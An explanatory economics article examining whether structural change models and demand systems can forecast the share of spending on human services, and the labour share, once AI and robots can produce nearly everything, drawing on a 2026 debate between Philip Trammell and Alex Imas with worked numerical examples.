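# Can models of structural change forecast the share of spending on human services after transformative AI?

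## What is the human services share, and why is it disputed?

The human services share is the share of consumer spending on goods and services that people buy partly because a person provides them. It includes concerts by live musicians, and therapy if the patient wants a person to listen. It does not include flour, however many people work at the mill, because buyers don't care whether a person milled it.

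Economists became interested in the human services share because of transformative AI, meaning AI that, together with robots, can do nearly all the work needed to produce goods and services. People would then earn a living from work mainly where buyers insist on a person, so their earnings would depend on how much buyers spend there. Economists usually approach the question through structural change, the long-run movement of spending and employment between the sectors of an economy. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay from the spring of 2026, the economist Alex Imas begins with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. Machinery made food cheap, people could eat only so much more of it, and workers moved into manufacturing and then into services. Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks AI will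 shift spending again, towards work that people value because a human does it. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, explains in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) why he doubts that such work can keep its share of spending in the long run.

### Services, service jobs and the labour share

Official statistics already contain a services share. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts private services-producing industries at 73.1 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Much of that has nothing to do with wanting a person to provide the service. It includes electricity and water, warehousing, wholesale and retail trade, finance, real estate, and "information", which covers software and streaming. Under the rules in the Bureau's *Rental Income of Persons* (2019), homeowners provide a housing service to themselves,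 so a retired couple who own their house outright count as consuming a service every month. The Bureau's chapter on consumer spending, *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2019), also has a special estimate for financial services that customers receive without paying for them.

The same rules leave out most of what people do for each other at home. A parent who looks after a child adds nothing to measured services, while a nanny who does the same work adds her whole wage. A shift from parents to nannies would therefore raise the human services share without giving any child more human attention.

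Counting service jobs does not measure the human services share much better. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, lists 1.9 million American waiters, 3.2 million cashiers and 4.2 million retail sales workers. Machines that could do much of this work have existed for years, and Ozimek takes the survival of the jobs as a sign that customers want "the human touch". That inference is reasonable for a waiter in a restaurant with ordering tablets on every table, but weaker for a cashier, since many shoppers queue for one only because scanning their own groceries is a chore. Head counts can also grow while a share shrinks. Ozimek reports more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. A reader commented under the essay that the population has grown about four and a half times since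 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, which leaves roughly half as many musicians per person.

The labour share is the share of national income paid for work, and it is the quantity most often at stake in arguments about AI and inequality. Estimates vary with the source and the part of the economy covered. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the traditional round figure of 60 per cent in a June 2026 interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measured 53.0 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. For the same quarter, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts workers' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income. Both are official measures, but the Bureau's covers businesses outside farming, while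 gross domestic income also includes government and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

All these quantities can diverge, as the example of a clinic illustrates. In the Patel interview, Imas described a doctor whose tasks have all been automated except delivering the diagnosis and offering support. If patients will pay extra for a doctor to have that conversation with them, Imas counts the job as part of the relational sector, his term for all work in which human involvement is part of what the buyer values. Suppose patients at a hypothetical clinic spend $10 million a year, and the clinic employs 50 people on a payroll of $7 million. Machines then take over the scans, blood tests, records and billing, leaving ten doctors who earn $2 million in total. Later, the patients stop caring whether a doctor talks to them. Later still, they spend the same money on diagnostic machines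 to keep at home.

| | Spending on services | Spending on human services | People employed | Share of clinic's takings paid for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10m | $10m | 50 | 70% |
| Machines do all but the conversation | $10m | $10m | 10 | 20% |
| Machines hold the conversation too | $10m | $0 | 0 | 0% |
| Patients buy machines for home | $0 | $0 | 0 | no clinic |

Between the top two rows, four-fifths of the jobs disappear, but the human services share stays the same. The spending counted in that share then falls by the full $10 million, although the national accounts would record no change in services. The definition counts the patient's whole fee even though only a fifth of it reaches a doctor. A high human services share is therefore compatible with very low earnings from work, and a forecast of one cannot substitute for a forecast of the other.

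### How budgets change as people get richer

Forecasts of any spending share use a few terms from demand theory, and one household's budget is enough to explain them. The figures are again invented. "Human services" here means things like restaurant meals, childcare and music lessons, and "everything else" means housing, transport, gadgets and streaming.

| | Spends $40,000 | Spends $80,000, same prices | Spends $40,000, "everything else" at half price |
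|---|---|---|---|
| Food at home | $8,000 (20%) | $12,000 (15%) | $10,300 (26%) |
| Human services | $4,000 (10%) | $12,000 (15%) | $8,000 (20%) |
| Everything else | $28,000 (70%) | $56,000 (70%) | $21,700 (54%) |

The first and second columns give two points on an Engel curve, which relates a household's total spending to its spending on one good at fixed prices. The curve's steepness is usually expressed as an income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand for a good when total spending rises by one per cent. Over this range it averages about 0.58 for food, 1.58 for human services and exactly 1 for everything else. Economists call a good with an elasticity above one a luxury, and its share of the budget grows as total spending rises.

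Ozimek makes a weaker claim than this. He describes the human touch as a "normal good", something people buy more of as their incomes rise, and admits that evidence is hard to find. Food in the table is also a normal good. The household buys 50 per cent more of it when its budget doubles, but food's share still falls from 20 to 15 per cent. The human services share can grow through rising incomes alone only if human services are a luxury. Imas offers some evidence that they are. In the American household spending survey for 2022, the top fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

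Demand is nonhomothetic if budget shares change as people get richer, even at fixed prices, as they do in the table, and homothetic if they stay the same. Nobody thinks real households have homothetic demand, but Trammell points out that macroeconomic models very often assume it because it lets the modeller add up many different goods into a single quantity called consumption. Such a model cannot predict that people will spend a larger share of their budgets on human services as they grow richer, even if they would.

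The third column adds a change in prices. The household still spends $40,000, but AI has halved the price of everything except food and human services, so its old basket now costs $26,000. If it bought exactly that basket, human services would take $4,000 of the $26,000, or about 15 per cent, even though the household bought no more of them than before. This change in shares, caused by changed relative prices, is the price effect. The household also has $14,000 left over, which makes it richer in real terms. It spends another $4,000 of that on human services, and this income effect raises their share to 20 per cent. For food, the two effects work in opposite directions. The price effect raises its share from 20 to 31 per cent, and the income effect then lowers it to 26 per cent.

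The price effect can also lower the human services share. Suppose the household, faced with very cheap streaming and very good machine tutors, halves its spending on human services to $2,000 and spends the difference on everything else. Human services then take less than 8 per cent of the $26,000. The two cases differ in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. A good that becomes relatively more expensive takes a larger share of spending if the elasticity is below one, and a smaller share if it is above one. Whether cheap machines raise or lower the human services share therefore depends on how good a replacement people find them.

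### How large is it now?

No statistical office publishes a human services share. The two sides estimate it from the closest official categories, and their figures differ widely.

Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic good" for a good that by its nature needs a human. A concert is one example, because employing human performers is part of what it means to put one on, even if robots could play every note as well. To give a sense of scale, he cites arts, entertainment and recreation, which make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, slightly less than mining. The sector's wages make up under 0.6 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives a more recent figure for the sector's output, $331.2 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. DBnomics' *Components of Value Added by Industry* divides the sector into two groups, with performing arts, spectator sports and museums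 in one and amusements, gambling and recreation in the other. The sector is an imperfect proxy for human-intrinsic goods, since it includes slot machines but not primary school teachers, even much-loved ones.

Imas's relational sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, personal trainers, clergy, guides and much of hospitality, and he thinks the stage performer is the wrong example to reason from. He says the sectors concerned employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That is around three in ten American jobs. But the number covers everyone in those sectors, including workers whom customers don't come to see, such as hospital billing clerks and restaurant dishwashers. It is also a count of jobs, so comparing it with a percentage of GDP requires knowing what the workers earn and what their customers pay.

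Most of the difference between the two figures comes from nursing, teaching and similar work, where Trammell and Imas disagree about more than how to classify jobs. Trammell cites haircuts, nursing and teaching as cases where people have kept their jobs because no machine could do the work. Imas believes patients are paying partly for the nurse's warmth and attention. Today's spending cannot settle which of them is right, because patients who can't choose a machine pay for a nurse either way. Imas conceded to Patel, "We don't have data to say, 'Here are relational jobs, here are not,'" and proposed surveys that would price the same service with and without a person in it.

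The answer also depends on the denominator. Trammell's percentages are shares of GDP, which includes investment and government spending, while the human services share is a share of consumer spending, which is roughly two-thirds of GDP in the United States. The numerators differ too, because an industry's contribution to GDP excludes the electricity and equipment hire it buys from other firms, whereas the price of a concert ticket covers them. Consumer spending also excludes most schoolteachers' work, since the US national accounts record public schools under government.

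Whether human services are measured as a share of consumer spending or of GDP could matter more after transformative AI. Suppose human services take 30 per cent of consumer spending, and consumer spending is two-thirds of GDP. Human services are then 20 per cent of GDP. If the owners of machines invest so much of their income in more machines that consumption falls to a third of GDP, the same 30 per cent of consumer spending is only 10 per cent of GDP. Patel made a similar point in the interview, saying that Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it pays for data centres.

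### The dispute of 2026

Trammell published his essay on 27 March 2026, Imas answered it in his own, and by 19 April Fortune (2026) was explaining the relational sector to business readers. Later that year, Clara Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026) described an "emerging consensus" that relationships are what will be left once machines do the rest. But Trammell and Imas still disagreed. Imas expects AI to make ordinary commodities cheap and real incomes high, and he expects both changes to shift spending and jobs towards the relational sector, which would stay a substantial part of the economy even if the labour share fell. Trammell accepts that, at any given time, richer people spend more of their budgets on human-intrinsic goods. But he expects new machine-made goods, which no one can buy today at any price, to keep drawing spending away, and he thinks the labour share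 will probably end up near zero. In a comment under Imas's essay, he objected that a model with a fixed list of goods leaves this out. Neither is certain. Imas agreed in the June interview that if new uses for machines multiply fast enough, and nothing similar happens on the human side, the labour share goes to zero however many human services people enjoy. Trammell called the shrinking share his central prediction but added that it could go either way.

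## How do structural change models predict spending shares?

Economists forecast spending shares by starting from today's budget, assuming a path for prices and incomes, and calculating the new shares with a demand system, a set of equations that gives a household's purchases at any prices and total spending. Shares can change because relative prices change (the price effect) or because incomes change (the income effect). Many growth models include only one of these effects. Those that include both differ in how much each effect can change shares, and they differ more as income grows.

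### The price effect

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) distinguishes work in which labour is only a means to the product from work in which labour is itself the product. Buyers of an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour it took, so manufacturers can keep reducing them. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour across its five musicians, and audiences would object if the musicians tried to reduce that.

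Suppose output per hour rises by 2 per cent a year in air conditioner factories and stays the same in concert halls. Wages have to rise about equally in both, because otherwise musicians would eventually leave for the factories. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year, the cost of making an air conditioner stays the same, because each hour of work also produces 2 per cent more, while a concert hall pays 2 per cent more every year for the same concert. After 35 years a concert costs twice as much relative to an air conditioner. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

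A rising relative price does not guarantee a rising share of spending. In one case Baumol worked out, buyers cut back in proportion to the price, so the ratio of spending on concerts to spending on air conditioners stays constant while the number of concerts per air conditioner falls towards zero. In another, buyers keep the two quantities in a fixed ratio, and almost all workers end up working in concert halls. Baumol thought education and retailing were closer to the second case. But he expected that theatres might come to depend on donations, haute cuisine might shrink to a small luxury trade, and amateurs would take over much else. Theatre and haute cuisine are human services, so the cost disease alone does not imply that the human services share will rise.

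Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, built Baumol's argument into a growth model with any number of sectors. The sectors differ only in how fast their productivity grows, and a sector's relative price rises by exactly as much as its productivity growth falls behind. Buyers have the same constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between any two goods or services. If the price of services doubles relative to goods, the ratio of spending on services to spending on goods is multiplied by 2^(1 − σ).

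Suppose a budget is split equally between goods and services, and the price of services then doubles relative to goods. If σ is 0.5, buyers purchase about 29 per cent fewer services per unit of goods, and the services share of spending rises to 59 per cent. If σ is 1, the share stays at 50 per cent, and if σ is 2, it falls to 33 per cent. When σ is below one and the productivity gap never closes, the share of consumer spending that goes to the sector with the slowest productivity growth approaches 100 per cent. Demand in this model is homothetic, so changes in income alone do not affect spending shares.

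A price effect alone cannot explain the American data. Boppart (2013), in *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model*, found that since the Second World War the share of consumer spending on goods had fallen by about 1 per cent a year, and the price of goods relative to services by about 1.6 per cent a year. If the budget is split equally, a 1 per cent fall in the goods share, from 50 to 49.5 per cent, lowers the ratio of goods spending to services spending by 2 per cent. The price effect can lower it by at most 1.6 per cent, and only if σ is zero, meaning that households never substitute between the two. Americans bought more services relative to goods even as services became relatively more expensive, which no constant elasticity of substitution can produce without an income effect.

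Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that American industries with stagnant technology had rising relative prices and falling relative output from 1948 to 2001. This is compatible with the rising relative output of services, because some service industries, such as telecommunications, have had fast productivity growth. Human services probably resemble Nordhaus's stagnant industries more than they resemble the service sector as a whole.

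### Stone-Geary demand, where income effects fade

Models with an income effect need nonhomothetic demand. In the classic version, Stone-Geary demand, households must buy a minimum amount of food before anything else. Mestieri's lecture slides, *Structural Transformation*, cover a 2001 variant by Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie in which households also start with a fixed quantity of services, which can be thought of as the cooking and cleaning they do for themselves.

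Suppose the minimum food costs $4,000 a year and the home-made services are worth $4,000. The household divides the rest of its resources in fixed proportions: 10 per cent to food, 30 per cent to manufactured goods and 60 per cent to services. At constant prices its budget looks like this:

| Total spending | Food | Manufactured goods | Bought services | Services share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | 20% |
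| $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| $400,000 | $44,000 | $120,000 | $236,000 | 59% |
| $4,000,000 | $404,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,396,000 | 59.9% |

A fourfold rise in spending adds 30 percentage points to the services share, the next tenfold rise adds 9, and a further tenfold rise adds less than 1. The effect of the $4,000 amounts shrinks from large to negligible as households get richer, so the services share in this system has a ceiling, here 60 per cent, and a rich economy is already close to it.

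Mestieri lists several objections. The system implies that very poor countries buy no services, which is false. It also implies that rich households' budgets stop changing as they get richer, which doesn't match household surveys. When economists fit the system to data, the income effect plays almost no role in rich countries. In one such exercise, the fixed amounts never exceeded 0.1 per cent of total spending in the United States.

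### Boppart's demand system

Boppart wanted income effects that persist. He used a member of a family called price-independent generalised linear demand, or PIGL, with two categories, goods and services. In his system the share of spending on goods is

goods share = β × (price of services / E)^η × (price of goods / price of services)^γ

and services take the rest. E is the household's total spending and β a constant that sets the starting level. The exponent η governs the income effect and γ the price effect. Boppart assumes that γ lies between zero and one and that η is no larger than γ.

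If η is 0.2, an illustrative value, and prices stay constant, each tenfold rise in spending multiplies the goods share by 0.63. A household that starts by spending 30 per cent of its budget on goods would spend 19 per cent after one tenfold rise and 12 per cent after two, so its services share would rise from 70 to 81 to 88 per cent. If spending kept growing, the services share would keep rising towards 100 per cent.

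Boppart chose this form because it reproduces the steady 1 per cent annual decline in the goods share. It also fits survey data from 164,628 American households, in which richer income groups spent a lower share on goods and the shares of all five groups fell roughly in parallel over time. The form has two drawbacks for forecasting. Only two categories can have their own income effects, so it cannot separate food from manufactured goods, or nursing from rent. The elasticity of substitution also changes as households grow richer, in a way that depends on η, so an estimate of the income effect constrains the estimate of the price effect.

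### Nonhomothetic CES

*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) avoids both drawbacks by using nonhomothetic constant elasticity of substitution (CES) preferences. These preferences allow any number of goods, each with its own income effect, and keep the elasticity of substitution the same at every income level.

Mestieri's slides derive the system by asking for the cheapest way to reach a given standard of living, C. The answer is that good i takes a share of the budget equal to

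share i = Ωᵢ × (price i × C^εᵢ / E)^(1 − σ)

Dividing the share of good i by the share of good j removes E, and taking logarithms gives the equation that economists estimate:

log(share i / share j) = (1 − σ) log(price i / price j) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − εⱼ) log C + constant

The symbols have these meanings:

- Share i and share j are the fractions of total spending on two goods, for example services and manufactured goods.
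- Price i / price j is their relative price.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution.
- εᵢ and εⱼ determine how strongly demand for each good responds to a higher standard of living. Only their ratios affect behaviour, so the authors set ε for manufacturing to 1.
- C is an index of real consumption, which measures how well off the household is.
- The constant reflects tastes. It equals log(Ωᵢ / Ωⱼ).

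The first term on the right is the price effect and the second is the income effect. C differs from total spending, E. With manufacturing as the reference good, log C equals log(E / price of manufactured goods) plus 1/(1 − σ) times the log of manufacturing's budget share. If manufacturing's share falls as a household gets richer, C grows more slowly than spending.

The parameter εᵢ also differs from good i's income elasticity, which is σ + (1 − σ) × εᵢ / ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of all the ε values, weighted by budget shares. Whether a good is a luxury therefore depends on the rest of the budget. In Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's draft of June 2020, manufactured goods have an income elasticity of 1.15 in Tanzania and 0.95 in the Netherlands, so they are a luxury in Tanzania and a necessity in the Netherlands. For services the figures are 1.29 and 1.04. As services come to dominate the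 budget, ε̄ approaches their own ε and their income elasticity falls towards one, but the effect of C on the ratio of one share to another never fades.

### What the estimates are

The household estimates use 60,925 observations from the American Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1999 to 2010. Comin and colleagues sorted spending into food at home, manufactured goods and services, and compared the budgets of richer and poorer households with similar characteristics. They used annual after-tax income to correct for errors in households' reports of quarterly spending. They estimated that σ is 0.26 and that ε is 0.65 higher for services than for manufactured goods. These values give the average household an income elasticity of 0.37 for food, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services.

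Under Stone-Geary demand, income effects should be weaker among the rich. When the authors divided the sample at median income, the gap in income effects between services and manufacturing was 0.75 in the poorer half and 0.59 in the richer half. The standard errors were 0.19 and 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The authors also studied India, where food takes 52 per cent of the average budget, against 12 per cent in the American sample. They lacked Indian price data and could estimate only relative values. The gap between services and manufacturing was 0.78 times the gap between manufacturing and food in India, compared with 0.81 times in the American sample.

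The country estimates cover 39 countries since the late 1940s, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, and use employment in each sector instead of spending. Here σ is 0.57, and the income parameter for services exceeds the one for manufacturing by only 0.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.60. The average income elasticity of services is 1.14. Ngai and Pissarides, who left income effects out of their model, cite cross-country work in which Falvey and Gemmell estimate this elasticity at one.

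"Services" in the household estimates covers housing, utilities, health care, restaurant meals, television subscriptions and other entertainment. Like the services share in official statistics, this category is far broader than human services. When Comin and colleagues used finer categories, they found large differences in income elasticity among services, so we can't tell from an estimate for services as a whole whether human services are more of a luxury than rent is.

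### How much of the change comes from income?

Comin and colleagues used the country estimates to divide past structural change between price and income effects. For employment in services relative to manufacturing, price effects alone account for 27 per cent of the within-country change that the model predicts, and income effects alone account for 84 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because prices and incomes did not move independently. The 2020 draft's figure of "over 73%" comes from subtracting the price effect from 100, which leaves 73 per cent for services relative to manufacturing and 98 per cent for agriculture relative to manufacturing.

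"Most" is the safest summary of how much structural change Comin and colleagues attribute to income effects, because the figure differs between versions of their paper. Their October 2019 revision gives a figure of over 75 per cent. In the abstract published in Econometrica in January 2021, they attribute "the bulk" of the change to income effects and give no percentage. The abstract on a web page for the article, listed under Comin and Mestieri (2021), gives over 80 per cent.

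Boppart (2014) estimated a smaller role for income, finding that income and price effects were roughly equally important in the United States. Part of the gap comes from the choice of demand system. Comin and colleagues generated artificial data for countries whose buyers had nonhomothetic CES demand, then fitted both nonhomothetic CES and PIGL to the data. PIGL attributed four times as much of the change to prices as nonhomothetic CES did. This test shows how PIGL goes wrong if nonhomothetic CES is correct, but not which system is correct. On the real data for the 39 countries, nonhomothetic CES accounts for 29 per cent of the variation in employment shares around each country's average, compared with 14 per cent for Stone-Geary and 13 per cent for PIGL.

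Comparing quantities with spending gives better evidence for a strong income effect. In the country data, the output of services relative to manufacturing in constant prices (quantity) has a correlation of 0.87 with the same ratio in current prices (spending). If only prices mattered and σ were below one, the two would move in opposite directions, because a sector whose relative price rose would gain spending and lose quantity. The fitted model gives a correlation of 0.71, even though this correlation was not used to estimate it.

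### A tenfold rise in real consumption

Suppose households spend $70 on services for every $30 on manufactured goods, ignoring food. If relative prices stay constant, the price term drops out. If C also rises tenfold, the ratio of services spending to manufacturing spending grows by a factor of 10 to the power (1 − σ)(ε for services − ε for manufacturing).

With the household estimates, the exponent is 0.74 × 0.65, or 0.481. Ten to that power is 3.03, so the ratio rises from 2.33 to 7.06 and services make up 88 per cent of the budget. With the country estimates, the exponent is 0.43 × 0.17, or 0.073, so the ratio rises only to 2.76 and services make up 73 per cent.

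| | Household estimates | Country estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Services share at the start | 70% | 70% |
| After C rises 10 times | 88% | 73% |
| After C rises 100 times | 96% | 77% |
| After C rises 1,000 times | 98% | 79% |

The same authors, using the same equation, produced one set of estimates in which services displace most of what remains of manufacturing and another in which services gain three percentage points. Some of the difference may arise because one set compares households' purchases within a country and the other follows countries' employment over time. The country estimates also depend on the choice of reference sector, which should make no difference in theory. The estimates above use manufacturing. Using an average of all three sectors instead lowered σ to 0.40 and raised the gap between services and manufacturing to 0.31, which would put services at 78 per cent after a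 tenfold rise in C.

For C to rise tenfold at constant prices, total spending has to rise about 33-fold under the household estimates and about 13-fold under the country estimates. If spending rises only tenfold, services reach 83 per cent of spending under the household estimates and still 73 per cent under the country estimates.

### Why one sector ends with the whole budget

Under both sets of estimates in the table, the share of spending on services approaches 100 per cent as C grows, if relative prices stay constant. The share of the good with the highest ε, divided by the share of any other good, is proportional to C raised to the power (1 − σ) × (the difference between their ε values). With σ below one, that exponent is positive, so the ratio grows without limit as C grows. Since shares add up to one, every other share must shrink towards zero. The share of a good with an intermediate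 ε, such as manufacturing, can rise for a while as food's share falls, but it eventually declines too. Services reach 99 per cent of spending after C has grown by a factor of about 2,400 under the household estimates, and roughly 10²² under the country estimates.

Changing prices can alter which sector comes to dominate spending. Comin and colleagues proved that if each sector's productivity grows at its own steady rate, in general only one sector keeps a significant share in the long run. When σ is below one, this is roughly the sector with the lowest ratio of growth in output per worker to ε. Suppose output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year in manufacturing, where ε is 1, and by 1 per cent in services, where ε is 1.65. The ratios are 2 and 0.6, so services end up with almost all spending. If output per worker in services grew by 4 per cent instead, their ratio would be 2.4 and manufacturing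 would dominate, because services would get cheaper faster than richer households increased their demand for them.

The limit also depends on how the modeller draws the categories. A model with a single services category gives that category the whole budget in the limit. If the modeller splits services into rent, health care, restaurants and entertainment, each with a different ε, only the one with the highest ε keeps a share of the budget in the limit at constant prices. Human services could therefore end up with the whole budget or almost none of it, depending on which category has the highest ε.

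Nobody has observed such a limit. In the American household sample, services took 61 per cent of the average budget. The model predicts a rise to 100 per cent because each ε is assumed to stay constant at every income, including incomes no one has ever had. Comin and colleagues also describe a more general form of their demand system, in which the income effect for each good can vary with the standard of living. They chose constant values because these give a simple equation to estimate and keep income effects from fading. In the general form, the services share could level off at 80 per cent, or start to fall, and still match every budget in their data.

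## What do these models predict once machines can make almost everything?

Comin and colleagues estimated their equations on economies where almost everything takes human work to make. After transformative AI, machines could supply all of this except human presence. If the range of goods otherwise stays as it is today, the labour share goes to zero in most models of full automation, but a modest change in the assumptions sends it towards 100 per cent.

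### Models with a single output

In an essay for Forethought, Trammell names half a dozen well-known models in which the labour share falls towards zero. Their shared logic is that if machines can do everything people do and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income. Trammell compares this to the way the world's non-Italians earn more in total than Italians because there are more of them.

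Restrepo (2025) divides work into bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth to continue, and supplementary work, which isn't. In this model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands. Labour's share of income converges to zero, even if some supplementary work is still done only by people. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. At that wage, people earn a tenth of total income if computers do nine times as much work as people, and a thousandth if computers do 999 times as much.

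Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar result with a different bottleneck. They expect the computers and robots that AI runs on to be the slowest-growing essential input, so the share of income going to this hardware gradually rises towards 100%. They say little about what people want to buy because they aim to compare taxes and transfers.

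Models like these treat everything the economy makes as one good, which people can either consume or turn into machines. Building a machine therefore always means giving up the same amount of consumption. Labour can keep a high share of income only if building machines requires people as much as consumer services do, and Trammell finds that implausible, since hardly anyone cares who assembled a factory robot. He also points out that machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades, which cannot happen in a one-good model. With only one consumption good, demand is also homothetic, so rising incomes alone cannot shift spending towards human services.

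### Trammell's counterexample

Trammell shows how much depends on this by giving machine-building and consumption separate formulas. Machines build more machines without any human help. Consumers get satisfaction from two things, machine output K and human services L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The formula does not favour human services, since machine output alone can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services can add at most 1. But each person can supply only a limited amount of human service, so L stays at 1 while K grows.

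In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit provides. For machine output that is 10e^(−K), and for human services it is e^(−L), or about 0.37. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives spending:

| Machine output per person (K) | Price of machine output, relative to human services | Machine spending per $1 of human services | Human services share |
|---|---|---|---|
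| 1 | 10 | $10.00 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | $7.36 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | $0.92 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | $0.01 | 99% |

Between K = 5 and K = 10, the quantity of machine output doubles but its relative price falls by a factor of 148, so spending on it falls by a factor of 74. Its price falls because people have so much of it that one more unit is almost worthless to them. Human services take nearly all the spending because they are the only thing people are still short of, even though losing all of them at K = 10 would reduce a person's total satisfaction by only about 6 per cent.

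Any formula that puts a ceiling on the satisfaction from machine output eventually gives the same result. If satisfaction grew with the logarithm of K, each doubling of K would halve the price, and the human services share would never change. If satisfaction grew faster than that, the share would fall towards zero. Trammell thinks the ceiling is hard to deny for a fixed list of goods. Someone with warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes and food, and robots that cook better than the best chefs, would rather have one concert ticket than twice as much of everything else. He rejects the example as a forecast mainly because he expects new goods to keep raising the ceiling.

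The example includes an income effect as well as a price effect. At the prices for K = 5 and with an average budget of $50,000, anyone with less than about $19,000 buys only machine output. A person with the average budget spends 52 per cent of it on human services, and the share approaches five-sixths for someone extremely rich.

Even with a fixed list, things other than human services might be scarce. Trammell mentions natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. If the formula includes one such good that is as scarce and as well liked as human services, the limit of the human services share falls from 100 to 50 per cent. With four such goods, it falls to 20 per cent. In a footnote to his essay, Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a lot of income.

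Trammell adds a group he calls contest goods, such as weapons, marketing and legal services, whose value depends on having more than a rival. If everyone's supply doubles, each side may want the next unit just as much. If the larger army always wins, military spending can take a growing share of income without limit. But if extra lawyers stop affecting verdicts beyond some point, the share spent on legal services eventually falls.

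### Imas's prediction

Imas also expects human services to grow, but he reasons from the history of structural change, in which cheaper goods and higher incomes moved spending to other sectors. He argues that the relational sector's share would grow even if AI raised productivity equally fast everywhere, as long as people want more relational services as they get richer. If the sector also automates more slowly, its relative prices rise, which increases its share further. Imas expects it to automate slowly because customers would value the services less if machines provided them, whereas in the past sectors automated slowly because machines could not do the work.

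In a technical note accompanying the essay, Imas assumes nonhomothetic CES demand, whose income effects do not fade, and productivity that grows at different rates in different sectors. He also assumes "mimetic" preferences, meaning that people want a thing more when others want it and cannot have it. He expects this demand to be hard to satisfy because people can always compare themselves with someone else.

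Suppose the relational sector starts with 20 per cent of spending, the price of commodities relative to its services falls by 90 per cent, and real consumption rises fivefold. Suppose also that the income effect multiplies the ratio of relational to commodity spending by the fourth root of the rise in real consumption. This effect is stronger than Comin and colleagues' country estimates imply and weaker than their household estimates imply. The income effect alone then raises the relational share to 27 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, adding the price effect raises the share to 54 per cent.

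Imas relies on the finding that income effects caused most past structural change. But a tenfold change in relative prices would be far larger than the postwar change between goods and services, so the price effect could matter much more than it used to. In the example, the price effect adds 27 percentage points and the income effect adds 7.

He expects demand for relational services to keep the labour share substantial in rich countries, though he does not expect it to rise or even stay at its present level. He is more worried about poorer countries, which have built their economies on making commodities for richer ones.

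High spending on the relational sector doesn't guarantee a substantial labour share. If the sector took 54 per cent of consumer spending and, like the automated clinic in the earlier example, paid a fifth of that to its workers, they would receive about 11 per cent of consumer spending. That is far below today's labour share, though whether it counts as substantial is debatable.

### What if machine services are good substitutes?

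The price effect raised the relational sector's share of spending in the example because the elasticity of substitution was below one. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022), however, found an elasticity slightly above one between two broad kinds of American services. It calls services "progressive" if their productivity grew faster than the service average, as in telecommunications and air transport, and "stagnant" if it grew more slowly, as in hospitals, schools and restaurants. Between 1947 and 2019, labour productivity rose by 2.35 per cent a year in progressive services and 0.33 per cent in stagnant ones.

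Until about 1970, both the price of stagnant services and spending on them rose relative to progressive services. After 1970 their relative price rose faster, but relative spending on them levelled off. Duernecker and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Stagnant services are more of a luxury, so rising incomes shifted spending towards them throughout, but buyers also switched to progressive services as the price gap widened. After 1970 the two effects roughly cancelled out. American household surveys from 1999 to 2015 support both parts of the explanation.

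The paper then proves a result that runs against Baumol's prediction for hard-to-automate services. If the two kinds are substitutes, there is a threshold for productivity growth in stagnant services, below which their share of spending falls to zero in the long run. This happens however strongly rising incomes favour them, so even a luxury's share can fall to zero while people get richer. Slow productivity growth makes stagnant services relatively more expensive, which drives buyers away, and it also slows the growth in real income that would have raised demand for them.

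The fitted model is nowhere near that limit. Its elasticity between the two kinds of services is 1.029, so when the relative price of stagnant services doubles, their spending relative to progressive services falls by only 2 per cent. Duernecker and colleagues ran the model forward to 2089, assuming that productivity keeps growing at past rates:

| | 1947 | 2019 | 2089 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
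| Goods, share of the economy | 45% | 20% | 11% |
| All services, share of the economy | 55% | 80% | 89% |
| Stagnant services, share of all services | 59% | – | 60% |

On these figures, stagnant services would make up about 53 per cent of the American economy in 2089, and both kinds of services still employ people after several hundred simulated years. The pattern may differ in Europe, where Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) found that some stagnant services expand greatly.

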